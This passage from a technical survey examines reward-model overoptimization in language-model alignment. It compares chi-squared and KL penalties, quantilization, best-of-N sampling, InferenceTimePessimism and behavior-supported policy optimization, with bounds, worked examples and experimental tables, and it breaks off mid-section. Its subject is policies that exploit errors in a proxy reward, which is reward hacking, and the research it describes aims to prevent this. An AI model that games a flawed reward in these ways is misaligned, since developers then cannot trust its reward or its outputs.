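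The RLHF result bears most directly on language models, and there the advantage of chi-squared is small. It beat KL by 0.13, about half the standard deviation of the KL runs. GPT-4o-mini preferred the responses of the median chi-squared policy to those of the reference policy 52.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for KL. (With single responses the density ratio can be computed directly, so these runs needed no discriminator. They also penalised χ² itself, not its square root.)

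However, chi-squared was more reliable. Its win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% across seeds, while one KL run fell to 11.9%. Chi-squared also earned more reward than the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients tested, and those five spanned a factor of 100. KL did so at two, which spanned a factor of about three. Huang and colleagues found a similar tolerance for a badly chosen penalty weight.

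The experimenters picked the best coefficients by looking at the true reward, which developers could not have done. A heavier penalty isn't always safer. In the glucose environment, the penalty on states and actions worked best at λ = 0.01, but at λ = 0.05 the median true reward was −113.3, well below the reference policy. The theorem rules out a result below the reference policy for an exact optimum, so the loss presumably came from errors in the estimated ratios or in policy training.

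### Retraining the discriminator

Liu and colleagues argue that ORPO trains its discriminator too little in each iteration, so its policies still visit state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits, where the theorem gives no guarantee. They reran ORPO with its original discriminator training and with much longer training. They also trained policies with their own method, Max-Min, which maximises a sharper bound. They chose r for Max-Min by its worst-case reward, without using the true reward. Their reference policies score differently from the earlier ones, so results are comparable only within each column.

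| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, longer discriminator training | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | – | 7.96 |
| Max-Min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |

The original ORPO fell below the reference policy in the pandemic simulator, and longer discriminator training fixed this. But the longer training reduced the true reward in the traffic and gridworld environments. Max-Min earned less than the original ORPO in three of the five environments, but its worst-case reward was higher. In RLHF, its worst-case reward was −0.10 standard deviations, compared with −1.84 for ORPO.

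Neither method offers a principled way to choose r. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from a sample labelled with the true reward, or starting with a moderate value. In the gridworld, Max-Min earned 8.24 when trained with r = 0.4 but only 0.37 with r = 0.9. The two papers' gridworld results for ORPO are hard to reconcile. With λ between 0.021 and 0.05, ORPO earned less than 1 in the rerun, but Laidlaw and colleagues report 8.61 at λ = 0.025 and 7.99 at λ = 0.05.

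Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers can check whether training has raised the bound above zero. In the rerun, Max-Min's worst-case reward was negative in all five environments, down to −268 standard deviations in the traffic environment. The reference policy scores zero on the same measure, so training never found the policy with the best guarantee. The Max-Min policies improved the true reward in every environment, but neither bound guaranteed any of those gains at the values of r used in training.

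## Caps on the density ratio and sampling at inference time

Penalties limit the density ratio indirectly, through a trade-off with reward. Developers can also cap the ratio directly, so that no response becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference policy. They can do this without training a new model, by drawing several responses to each prompt from the reference policy and using the reward model to choose among them. Researchers call this inference-time alignment. The sampling and selection together define the new policy, so its density ratios depend on the selection rule.

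### The best policy under a cap

The earlier bound on reward error under a cap of M also holds for any harm h(x,y) that is never negative:

E_π[h] = E_ref[w · h] ≤ M · E_ref[h].

A cap on the density ratio limits even harms that nobody has measured or thought of. If the reference policy reveals private data in one response in 100,000, a policy with a cap of 10 does so in at most one in 10,000.

The capped policy with the highest mean proxy reward is built by raising each response's probability to M times its reference probability, starting with the highest-scoring response and continuing down until the probabilities add up to one. Any other policy within the cap gives some probability to a lower-scoring response while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, so its mean score cannot be higher. The chosen responses make up the top 1/M of the reference policy's probability, so with a cap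 of 10, the best policy samples from the top 10% of reference responses by proxy reward.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this rule for AI agents in general and called it quantilization. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a flawed goal. A q-quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, so its cap is M = 1/q.

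In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's guarantee for a true reward that equals the proxy reward minus some hidden cost. If the cost averages k under the reference policy, a quantilizer with a density-ratio cap of 1/q has a mean true reward of at least its mean proxy reward minus k/q. If the reference policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and k is 0.005, the guaranteed mean true reward is 0.495 for the reference policy, 0.90 with a cap of 10, and 0.495 again with a cap of 100. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same maximum ratio has a better guarantee, because all the hidden cost might fall on the response with the largest ratio.

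This argument counts against the natural alternative of searching for the single response with the best combination of proxy reward and reference probability. *when to use quantilization* points out that such a search still selects one action. If that response has a reference probability of p, its density ratio is 1/p, which is enormous for all but very short responses.

### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

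The guarantee requires the hidden part of the reward to be bounded above. Suppose 1% of reference responses carry a hidden benefit of 1,000 points and another 1% a hidden harm of 1,000. The hidden reward averages zero, so the reference policy looks harmless, but a quantilizer with a cap of 10 could produce the harmful responses ten times as often and the beneficial ones never, losing 100 points on average. Carey proves that if hidden rewards are unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden harms are bounded but hidden benefits are not, either imitation or outright maximisation has the best guarantee.

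The cap must also apply to the whole sequence of actions. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and ratios multiply over successive choices. An agent that makes ten decisions, each with a cap of 10, can make a sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. For a language model, a cap on each token likewise does little to limit the ratio for the complete response.

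Carey tested quantilizers in two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed proxy reward. The quantilizers were trained to imitate the top-scoring human demonstrations, and they earned more true reward than agents that maximised the proxy in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game. The quantilizers only approximated the ideal policy, using a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so the results reflect imitation error as well as the rule itself.

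### How far best-of-N moves from the reference policy

The most common form of inference-time alignment is best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It also caps the density ratio. Let u be the fraction of reference responses that score below a given response, and assume that scores are continuous, so that there are no ties. The winner's u is below some value t only if all N draws are, which has probability t^N. Differentiating gives the density ratio:

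w = N · u^(N−1).

The ratio rises towards N for the very best responses and is close to zero for most others. Averaging w and log w under the new policy gives

χ² = N²/(2N − 1) − 1 = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1) and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives both formulas and shows that they are exact for continuous scores and upper bounds otherwise. These bounds can be far above the true value. If the reference policy can produce only two responses, with equal probability, no policy's KL divergence from it can exceed 0.69 nats, but the usual KL formula gives 3.17 nats for N = 64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a tighter bound on the KL divergence that accounts for how likely each response is.

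The table compares best-of-64 with two quantilizers, again for continuous scores.

| | Best-of-64 | Quantilizer, top 1/64 | Quantilizer, top 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| KL (nats) | 3.17 | 4.16 | 3.47 |
| χ² | 31.25 | 63 | 31 |
| Average percentile of proxy reward | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.4 |

With the same cap as best-of-64, the quantilizer reaches a higher proxy reward but moves farther from the reference policy on average, because it raises the probability of every response it keeps by the full factor the cap allows. With half that cap, it roughly matches best-of-64 in χ² and proxy reward and gives twice the protection against an unknown harm.

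Developers can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N responses and returning one of the best j at random. No response can then become more than N/j times as likely, so choosing among the best 10 of 640 has the same cap as best-of-64.

### Why more draws can make the answer worse

The number of draws in best-of-N also sets the cap, so using more computation to draw more samples loosens the constraint. The earlier example with a safe, a good, a bad and a filler response shows this effect. The fitted reward wrongly gives the top score to the bad response, which has a reference probability of 0.005. The figures are calculated with ties broken at random, and the last column shows a quantilizer with M = N.

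| N | Probability of bad | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.255 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.480 | 0.461 | 0.490 |
| 8 | 0.039 | 0.518 | 0.479 | 0.480 |
| 64 | 0.274 | 0.637 | 0.363 | 0.340 |
| 200 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.183 | 0.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

A few draws almost always include the safe response and rarely include the bad one. With several hundred draws, the bad response usually appears, and best-of-N selects it whenever it does. Beyond 134 draws, best-of-N is worse than the reference policy. The quantilizer fails in the same way if its cap is too loose. A cap of 2 would score 0.495, more than any KL or chi-squared penalty in this example, but only because the safe response happens to need a ratio of exactly two.

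How fast the damage grows depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the KL bound given earlier limits the mean error of the returned response to about 2.5s at N = 64 and 5.1s at N = 1,000,000. Rare, large errors are worse. Suppose the reward model's only error is to overrate one response in 2,500 by half a point and rank it first, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0001. Best-of-25 returns that response 1% of the time, for a mean error of 0.005, while best-of-2,500 returns it 63% of the time, for a mean error of 0.32.

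Win rates can hide a loss of true reward if the reward model is the judge. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that best-of-N beats a single reference response on proxy reward with probability N/(N + 1), even when its true reward is falling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-N must eventually lose true reward, and proposes HedgeTune, a method for choosing the sampling parameter.

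### Bounds on the shortfall of best-of-N

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the χPO paper, addresses the same question at inference time. It takes the reward model as given and fixes one prompt, so ε² is now the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses to that prompt. C and R_max are defined as before.

They first prove a limit for every method, however many responses it draws. For any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, some problem forces a shortfall of at least ¼ · √(C · ε²). Best-of-N doesn't generally reach this limit. Up to constant factors, and once N is somewhat larger than C, its shortfall is at most

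R_max · C · L/N + √(N · ε²), where L = log(R_max/ε).

The first term is the error from drawing too few responses. N draws are enough to imitate the comparator only on responses where its density ratio is below about N, and the comparator puts at most C/N of its probability on responses with a higher ratio. The second term comes from applying the transfer inequality again, since the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is at most N.

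The best N for this bound is about (R_max · C · L/ε)^(2/3), which gives a shortfall of order (R_max · C · L · ε²)^(1/3). For fixed C, and ignoring the logarithm, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit for all methods shrinks in proportion to ε. Making ε 1,000 times smaller therefore reduces the shortfall by a factor of 100 and the limit by a factor of 1,000.

A lower bound matches the slower rate. For every N, there is a well-covered problem where best-of-N falls short by about ε^(2/3), so no rule that sets N from C and ε alone can guarantee a faster rate. But the hard problem may differ from one N to another, so the theorem does not rule out a developer doing better by trying several values of N and checking the results against the true reward.

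Best-of-N does better if the comparator's maximum ratio, written C_∞, is small. The first term then falls exponentially, as R_max · exp(−N/C_∞), and with N of about C_∞ · L the shortfall is of order

√(C_∞ · ε² · L).

A tuned N is therefore enough, up to the logarithm, when C_∞ is close to C. The two are equal if the comparator is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. If the reference policy solves a problem 5% of the time, both are 20, and with ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1 the rule gives about 92 draws, which have a 99% chance of including a correct answer. But if a comparator gives one response with probability 0.999 at a ratio of 2 and another with probability 0.001 at a ratio of 1,000, C is only about 3 while C_∞ is 1,000, so the second guarantee is far too weak.

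### The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm

Huang, Block and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm that sets the strength of the constraint separately from the number of draws. It samples from the policy that a chi-squared penalty would select in training, whose density ratio is w = max(0, (r̂ − k)/β). This ratio can be zero, which forced χPO to add a KL term, but the zeros do no harm here because the reward model is explicit. The algorithm has four steps.

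1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold k at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − k)/β) over the N responses equals one. Start with k equal to the mean score minus β. If k is not below the lowest score, drop the lowest-scoring responses from the calculation and solve for k again, until every remaining score exceeds it.
3. Give each response the weight max(0, (r̂ − k)/β), which estimates its density ratio under the target policy.
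4. Go through a new set of N draws in order. Accept each one with probability equal to its weight divided by (R_max − k)/β, the largest weight possible, and return the first accepted response. If the algorithm accepts none, return one extra draw from the reference policy.

Suppose five responses have the scores below and R_max is 1. The threshold is 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 0.02 at β = 0.5.

| Proxy score | Weight, β = 0.1 | Chance of acceptance | Weight, β = 0.5 | Chance of acceptance |
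|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 0.36 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0.76 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0.96 | 49% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 20% | 1.16 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 80% | 1.76 | 90% |

If these five responses were the only possible ones and equally likely, best-of-N with many draws would almost always return the one scored 0.9. InferenceTimePessimism would return it 80% of the time at β = 0.1 and 35% at β = 0.5, however large N is.

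### Guarantee and number of draws

If N is at least of order (R_max/β) · log(R_max/(β · ε)), the shortfall is at most √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β up to constant factors, as in the χPO theorem. With β = ε/√C, all three terms are of order √(C · ε²), which matches the limit that applies to every method. The guarantee requires no bound on C_∞, but as with χPO, developers do not know the best β.

More draws bring the algorithm closer to its target policy without changing the target. Huang, Block and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity, but the term is slightly too strong. As they explain in a footnote, performance can decline as N grows if it started above the guaranteed level, although the bound still holds.

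The target policy's density ratio has the same cap as χPO's, 1 + R_max/β, so at β = 0.1 and R_max = 1 the expected value of any non-negative harm is at most 11 times its value under the reference policy. The target policy weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold, whereas a quantilizer weights all the responses it keeps equally.

The cap also makes sampling practical, because the number of draws needed for rejection sampling is roughly proportional to the largest ratio. At β = 0.1, that means about 10 draws, times a logarithmic factor. A KL penalty of the same weight allows ratios up to about 22,000. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses another way to approximate the KL-penalised policy and finds a similar dependence on the largest ratio, W. After n draws, the mean reward falls short of the target policy's by a fraction of at most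 (W − 1)/(W − 1 + n). With W at 21,600, as in the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response at β = 0.1, reducing this bound to 10% would take about 194,000 draws.

For the best guarantee, InferenceTimePessimism needs on the order of R_max · √C/ε draws, again times a logarithmic factor. Some dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable, because any method that uses N draws, with N less than about 1/ε, has a shortfall of order 1/N on some problem. Best-of-N reaches its weaker guarantee with only about ε^(−2/3) draws.

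### Experiments on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct. They used five open language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models, ranging in size from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (about 8 billion). For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses and resampled from them 50 times.

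The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the reference policy, with standard errors. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws, and InferenceTimePessimism used up to that many, with its best β.

| Reference policy | OASST, pessimism | OASST, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 12.4 ± 0.9 | 13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 ± 0.9 | −3.1 ± 1.2 | 4.8 ± 0.8 | 5.9 ± 0.9 |
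| Mistral-7B | 4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 | 53.2 ± 1.8 | 63.7 ± 1.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 ± 1.3 | −4.4 ± 1.9 | 29.7 ± 1.2 | 30.5 ± 1.4 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N made every model less accurate than its unselected responses, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented this drop. The largest difference was on MATH with Mistral-7B, where accuracy rose 10% with pessimism and fell 20% with best-of-N. Even with pessimism, though, the weak reward model brought only small gains on GSM8K, and switching to a better reward model helped far more than switching algorithms.

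With the strong reward model, best-of-N was ahead for all four models, but the lead was clear only for Mistral-7B. ARMO-RM's scores on one GSM8K question may explain why. It gave its highest score to a correct answer, so choosing the top-scoring answer was safe. Huang, Block and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may be too conservative in such cases.

Across the 44 combinations of model, task and reward model in their tables, InferenceTimePessimism was ahead of best-of-N in 28, behind in 15 and level in one, and many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because it used the best β they tried, while best-of-N used a fixed N known to be large. They found that best-of-N performs about as well when N is well chosen. They attribute this to right-or-wrong scoring, which makes C_∞ equal to C for the best policy. They expect a larger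 gap on tasks such as grading whole proofs, but have not yet tested this. A small trial on 128 open-ended questions from AlpacaEval 2 was too noisy to separate the methods.

The prediction about N held up better. Accuracy with InferenceTimePessimism rose or stayed nearly level as N grew over a fairly wide range of β, with a slight dip at small values of β. Avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required tuning. In the experiments, the algorithm fell back on best-of-N when it accepted no response, which happens more often when N is small compared with 1/β.

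*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also criticises InferenceTimePessimism as overly conservative, because it can reject better responses that are only slightly unusual. Its method, caution, trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It then lowers the score of any candidate whose features this network predicts poorly, and returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. On GSM8K, caution's accuracy kept improving with N, while that of standard best-of-N rose and then fell. Caution sets no explicit cap below N on the density ratio, so its protection depends on how well the second network detects responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

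## Keeping the policy to responses the reward data support

Penalties and caps limit how much more likely a response may become. A support constraint instead restricts the policy to responses that appear in the data, but lets it spread its probability over them in any way. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and cannot try anything new.

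### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

Many offline methods learn a value function Q(s,a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning repeatedly replaces each estimate with the immediate reward plus the highest estimated value in the next state. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, point out that this highest value may belong to an action missing from the data, so there is no data to correct it. The error then spreads to the values of earlier states. In one of their experiments, a standard algorithm trained on an expert's record of controlling a simulated running robot earned negative returns while its value estimates were very large and positive, and more data did not help.

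A support constraint allows an action only if the policy that produced the data takes it with a probability above some threshold. Other methods, such as a KL constraint, keep the new policy's probabilities close to the data policy's. Suppose the data policy picks uniformly at random among ten actions. A new policy that always takes the best action has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the data policy. A budget of 0.1 nats would let it take that action only about 26% of the time, even though the data contain plenty of evidence on all ten. A support constraint with a threshold of 5% would let it take the best action every time.

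Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off in setting the threshold as a two-term bound on the shortfall from the optimal policy. The first term is the reward lost because the best policy may lie outside the allowed set. The second is a coverage coefficient for the allowed policies multiplied by the largest error among allowed actions, averaged over the states in the data. It depends on the largest error, as the earlier bound for support constraints did. Raising the threshold reduces the second term but can increase the first.

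Their algorithm, BEAR, has to approximate the constraint because the probabilities of the policy that produced the data are unknown. It compares a few actions from the data with a few from the new policy, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With only four or five samples, MMD is too crude to detect most differences in probability, so it roughly tests whether the two sets of actions fall in the same region. On simulated robots, BEAR was the only method tested that learned well from both random and near-optimal data. Replacing MMD with a KL constraint worked well in some cases, including on optimal data, but did worse on medium-quality data, even after hand-tuning.

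*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that BEAR stops the value function from generalising beyond the data, and that the case for MMD as a test of support is mostly empirical. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) distinguishes beneficial from harmful actions outside the data and reports that the learned value function gives much higher values to the beneficial ones. This is weak evidence that they are beneficial, since the value function's errors on such actions are the original problem.

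### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) applies a support constraint to language models one token at a time. The state s is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action a is the next token. The paper's method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), uses a model, written π_data(a|s) here, that predicts the next token in the reward model's training responses. A token is supported if π_data gives it a probability above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are.

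Because BSPO models the data directly, the data need not come from the reference policy, as χPO's guarantee assumes.

BSPO changes the Bellman operator, the rule that updates each value from the values that follow it. With s′ as the text after adding token a, and a′ as the token after that, the new rule is

- r(s,a) + γ · E_π[Q(s′,a′)] if a is supported in s, which is the ordinary update, and
- Q_min otherwise, where Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ) is the lowest value possible.

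However highly the reward model scores the finished response, an unsupported token therefore gets the lowest value.

Dai and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two value functions reduces the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. For supported tokens, the rewards cancel and γ multiplies the remaining difference. For unsupported tokens, both results are Q_min, so the difference is zero. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single value function, the operator's fixed point.

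At the fixed point, every unsupported token has the value Q_min, and every supported token has a value between Q_min and its ordinary value. If the policy produces only supported tokens, they keep their ordinary values. The paper's claim that BSPO penalises unfamiliar tokens "without affecting" familiar ones is therefore exact only for such a policy. Until the policy stops producing unsupported tokens, a supported token also loses value if it tends to lead to one.

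Dai and colleagues' last result is about a policy that switches in each round to the highest-valued token in every state. They prove that this policy becomes supported and then improves every round until it is the best supported policy. Improving here means earning more of the reward the algorithm receives, which in RLHF is the proxy reward. The proxy reward also rises during overoptimization, so the theorem alone cannot rule it out. Discounting aside, the best supported policy always gives the supported response with the highest proxy score.

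The proofs use the data only to divide tokens into two groups. They would also work for a random list of allowed tokens, provided every state had at least one. Only the assumption that the reward model is reliable on supported responses connects the proofs to the true reward.

### The ScoreLM model

Dai and colleagues build their reward model by keeping the language model's output layer and adding the score beside it, so one network, ScoreLM, supplies both the reward and π_data. Its loss is

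preference loss + α · E[−log π_data(a|s)],

where the preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, the mean runs over tokens in the reward data, and α is 0.01. ScoreLM's accuracy on held-out comparisons was about the same as a standard reward model's at all three sizes tested, and it added almost nothing to the cost of training.

During reinforcement learning, a second network, the critic, predicts the value of the text so far. BSPO trains it to predict −15 whenever the latest token is unsupported, and PPO then makes such tokens less likely without strictly forbidding them. Replacing −15 with −10, −20 or −25 made little difference.

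### Accuracy on supported and unsupported responses

To test their assumption, Dai and colleagues collected responses that a policy produced during ordinary PPO training. They paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the proxy and a larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward, scored the same response higher. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the two reward models agreed, for three random seeds.

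| Run | Supported responses (%) | Unsupported responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91 | 58.10 |
| 2 | 71.56 | 62.25 |
| 3 | 74.81 | 59.01 |

The proxy did about as well on supported responses as on its test set, but not much better than guessing on unsupported ones. The gap appeared in every run, though it was only about nine percentage points in the second.

Support may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, which also gave PPO more time to find responses that the proxy overrated. PPO's responses also grew towards the maximum length in these experiments, and a longer response is more likely to include an unsupported token. If the proxy overrated long responses, it would be less accurate on the unsupported group even if the rare tokens did no harm. Comparing responses of similar length from the same stage of training would help separate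 these effects.

Even on supported responses, the proxy was wrong about a quarter of the time, which leaves overrated responses for training to find.

### Experiments with five baselines

The main experiments started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. A reward model based on Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, supplied the true reward and relabelled 30,000 examples to train the proxies. The proxies had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with five other methods:

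- PPO without a KL penalty,
- PPO with a KL penalty on each token,
- constrained PPO, which tries to hold the proxy reward at the level where earlier runs began to overoptimize,
- an ensemble of four reward models that lowers the score when they disagree, and
- the same kind of ensemble using the lowest of the four scores.

BSPO reached the highest true reward with all three proxies, and its true reward kept rising throughout training. With most of the other methods, the proxy reward rose while the true reward eventually fell. Unsupported tokens became much more common as those methods overoptimized, but stayed rare under BSPO. BSPO also kept improving at KL divergences where runs with several different KL penalty weights had already begun to lose true reward, so it did not succeed merely by staying closer to the starting model.

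The advantage held when Dai and colleagues added 15% label noise to the proxy's training data, and when they switched to a smaller dataset, AlpacaFarm. They also tried Regularized Preference Optimization, which adds an SFT loss to DPO. It beat Alpaca-7B in 71% of comparisons but BSPO in only 30%. Part of that difference may arise because BSPO trains on new responses scored by a reward model, while DPO and its variants do not.

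In a more realistic test, the reward model learned directly from the UltraFeedback preference data, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps (%) | After 158 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

PPO ended up worse than the model it started from, while BSPO kept improving. The results have no error bars, and the test did not include a separate run with a KL penalty, the usual safeguard. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences vary more than a model's judgments.

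### The threshold for unsupported tokens

A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so under the formal definition every token is supported and BSPO is the same as ordinary PPO. In practice, Dai and colleagues count a token as unsupported if its probability is at most 0.0001. They describe this threshold as a guard against errors in the model of the data, but without it BSPO would not constrain the policy.

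Thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ all prevented overoptimization in their tests, while 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ gave slower improvement. They suggest that 10⁻³ rejects some familiar tokens and 10⁻⁷ admits some unfamiliar ones. The working range spans a factor of 100, so the threshold doesn't have to be very precise, but the theory gives no way to find this range for another model or dataset.

A threshold that seems tiny for one token can matter over a whole response. If the tokens below it have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token response drawn from π_data itself has only a 13% chance of being fully supported. If the combined probability is 0.1%, the chance is 82%.

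Dai and colleagues note that the reward model may also be unreliable on every response to a prompt unlike those in its training data. The next-token model would still give many continuations a high probability, so they could all pass the token test.

### Supported tokens can form an uncovered response

A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 given the text before it, has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ under π_data. BSPO still treats it as supported, because each token's probability is 100 times the threshold. A response with 199 tokens of probability 0.9 and one of probability 0.00005 is far more likely, at about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but BSPO treats it as unsupported because that one token falls below the threshold.

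Almost any long response has a tiny probability, so a tiny probability alone doesn't show that a response is unlike the data. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one third, the response's probability would be about 10⁻⁹⁵. But ordinary text usually has many predictable tokens and only some surprising ones, so a response in which every token had a probability of 1% would be very unlike the data, even though no single token would stand out.

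The flaw does not need to be so improbable, either. The one-in-a-million response from the earlier example could consist of ten tokens, each with a probability of about 25%. No reasonable token threshold would exclude it. If the reward model gave it the top score, the optimal policy under the support constraint would produce it every time, with a density ratio of a million relative to the data.

The same gap appears in the work of Kumar and colleagues. They bound the coverage coefficient of the allowed policies, but the bound grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest state those policies can reach. A robot can often reach the same state by many routes, which may keep that probability from becoming too small. In a language model, the state is the entire text so far. Just before the last token in the 200-token example, the state has a probability of 10⁻³⁹⁸, so the bound is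 too large to be useful.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) study learning from comparisons of whole sequences of states and actions, where the reward can depend on the complete sequence. They prove that a learner can match a target policy if the data cover that policy's complete sequences, and give lower bounds to show why this coverage is needed. Weaker coverage is enough in standard reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward after each step.

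Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the requirement can be relaxed when the true reward is the sum of per-step rewards. The data then need only cover each state-action pair that the target policy reaches, even if people compare only complete sequences. But if a task succeeds only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H sequences for H steps, even with good coverage of the pairs. For example, if the data come from choosing at random between two actions at each of 200 steps, each correct action appears half the time, but the fully correct sequence appears about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts. A proof that one wrong step would invalidate is closer to this case than to one where step rewards add up.

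Ren and Xie's positive result does not justify relying on token support. When the state is the whole text so far, the last state and action together make up the complete response, so covering that pair means covering the response. Their result would help only if a much smaller summary of the text could serve as the state.

Dai and colleagues argue that a single unfamiliar token makes the reward model's errors build up over the rest of the response. This is a reason to distrust responses that contain such a token, but it does not show that other responses are safe. The best evidence that they are safe is that the true reward kept rising under BSPO. But those runs lasted only three epochs, and PPO changes the policy in small steps, so they probably ended far from the best policy the support constraint allows, where the risk is greatest.

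A reward model may generalise well enough to score poorly covered responses correctly. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a study of how pre-training prepares models for later training, warns that measuring coverage by a model's predicted probabilities may be too conservative because it ignores what the model's internal representations of different texts have in common.

A KL penalty can provide some of the protection that token support lacks, because it adds up over the response. If the reference policy also gave each of the 200 tokens a probability of 0.01, always producing that response would give a KL divergence of 921 nats, a penalty of 92 points of reward at β = 0.1. A single token with a reference probability of 10⁻⁵ would add at most 11.5 nats, or about 1.2 points, so the token threshold is much stricter than the KL penalty in that case. The published pseudocode for BSPO includes a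 KL penalty alongside the support constraint.

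## What the stronger constraints cost in reward

A constraint that depends only on probabilities cannot distinguish a rare good response from an equally rare bad one. In the example with a safe, a good, a bad and a filler response, the good and bad responses are equally rare. At β = 0.1, χPO's mixed penalty limits the probability of whichever one the reward model ranks first to 3%, while a KL penalty lets it reach 60%.

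### A rare correct response

Suppose a prompt has one correct response, with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴ and a reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0. Suppose the reward model also scores every response correctly, so there is no error for the constraint to limit.

Write p for the reference probability of the correct response and q for its probability under the new policy. The KL-optimal policy has

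q = p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β)),

which is 0.69 at β = 0.1. With a penalty of (β/2) · χ² instead, the optimum is

q = p + p(1 − p)/β,

or 1 once p is at least β. At β = 0.1 this gives 0.0011. The mean true reward equals q in this example, so the chi-squared policy earns almost nothing on a prompt where the KL policy earns 0.69.

Raising the correct response to a probability of 0.9 requires a KL divergence of about 8 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 8,100. The change increases reward by 0.9 points. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.8 points and the chi-squared penalty is 405 points.

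### How the cost grows with rarity

For any event, such as "the answer is correct", the cheapest way to raise its probability from p to q is to scale up every response in the event by the same factor and scale down the rest. The divergences are then

KL = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) and χ² = (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)).

For a fixed q and a small p, the KL divergence is close to q · log(1/p), up to an additive constant, and χ² is close to q²/p. If the event becomes ten times rarer, the KL divergence rises by at most 2.3 nats, while χ² becomes about ten times as large. The table shows the KL divergence and χ² needed to reach q = 0.9. The last two columns give the β at which each penalised optimum reaches it, again with a reward of 1 for the event and 0 otherwise.

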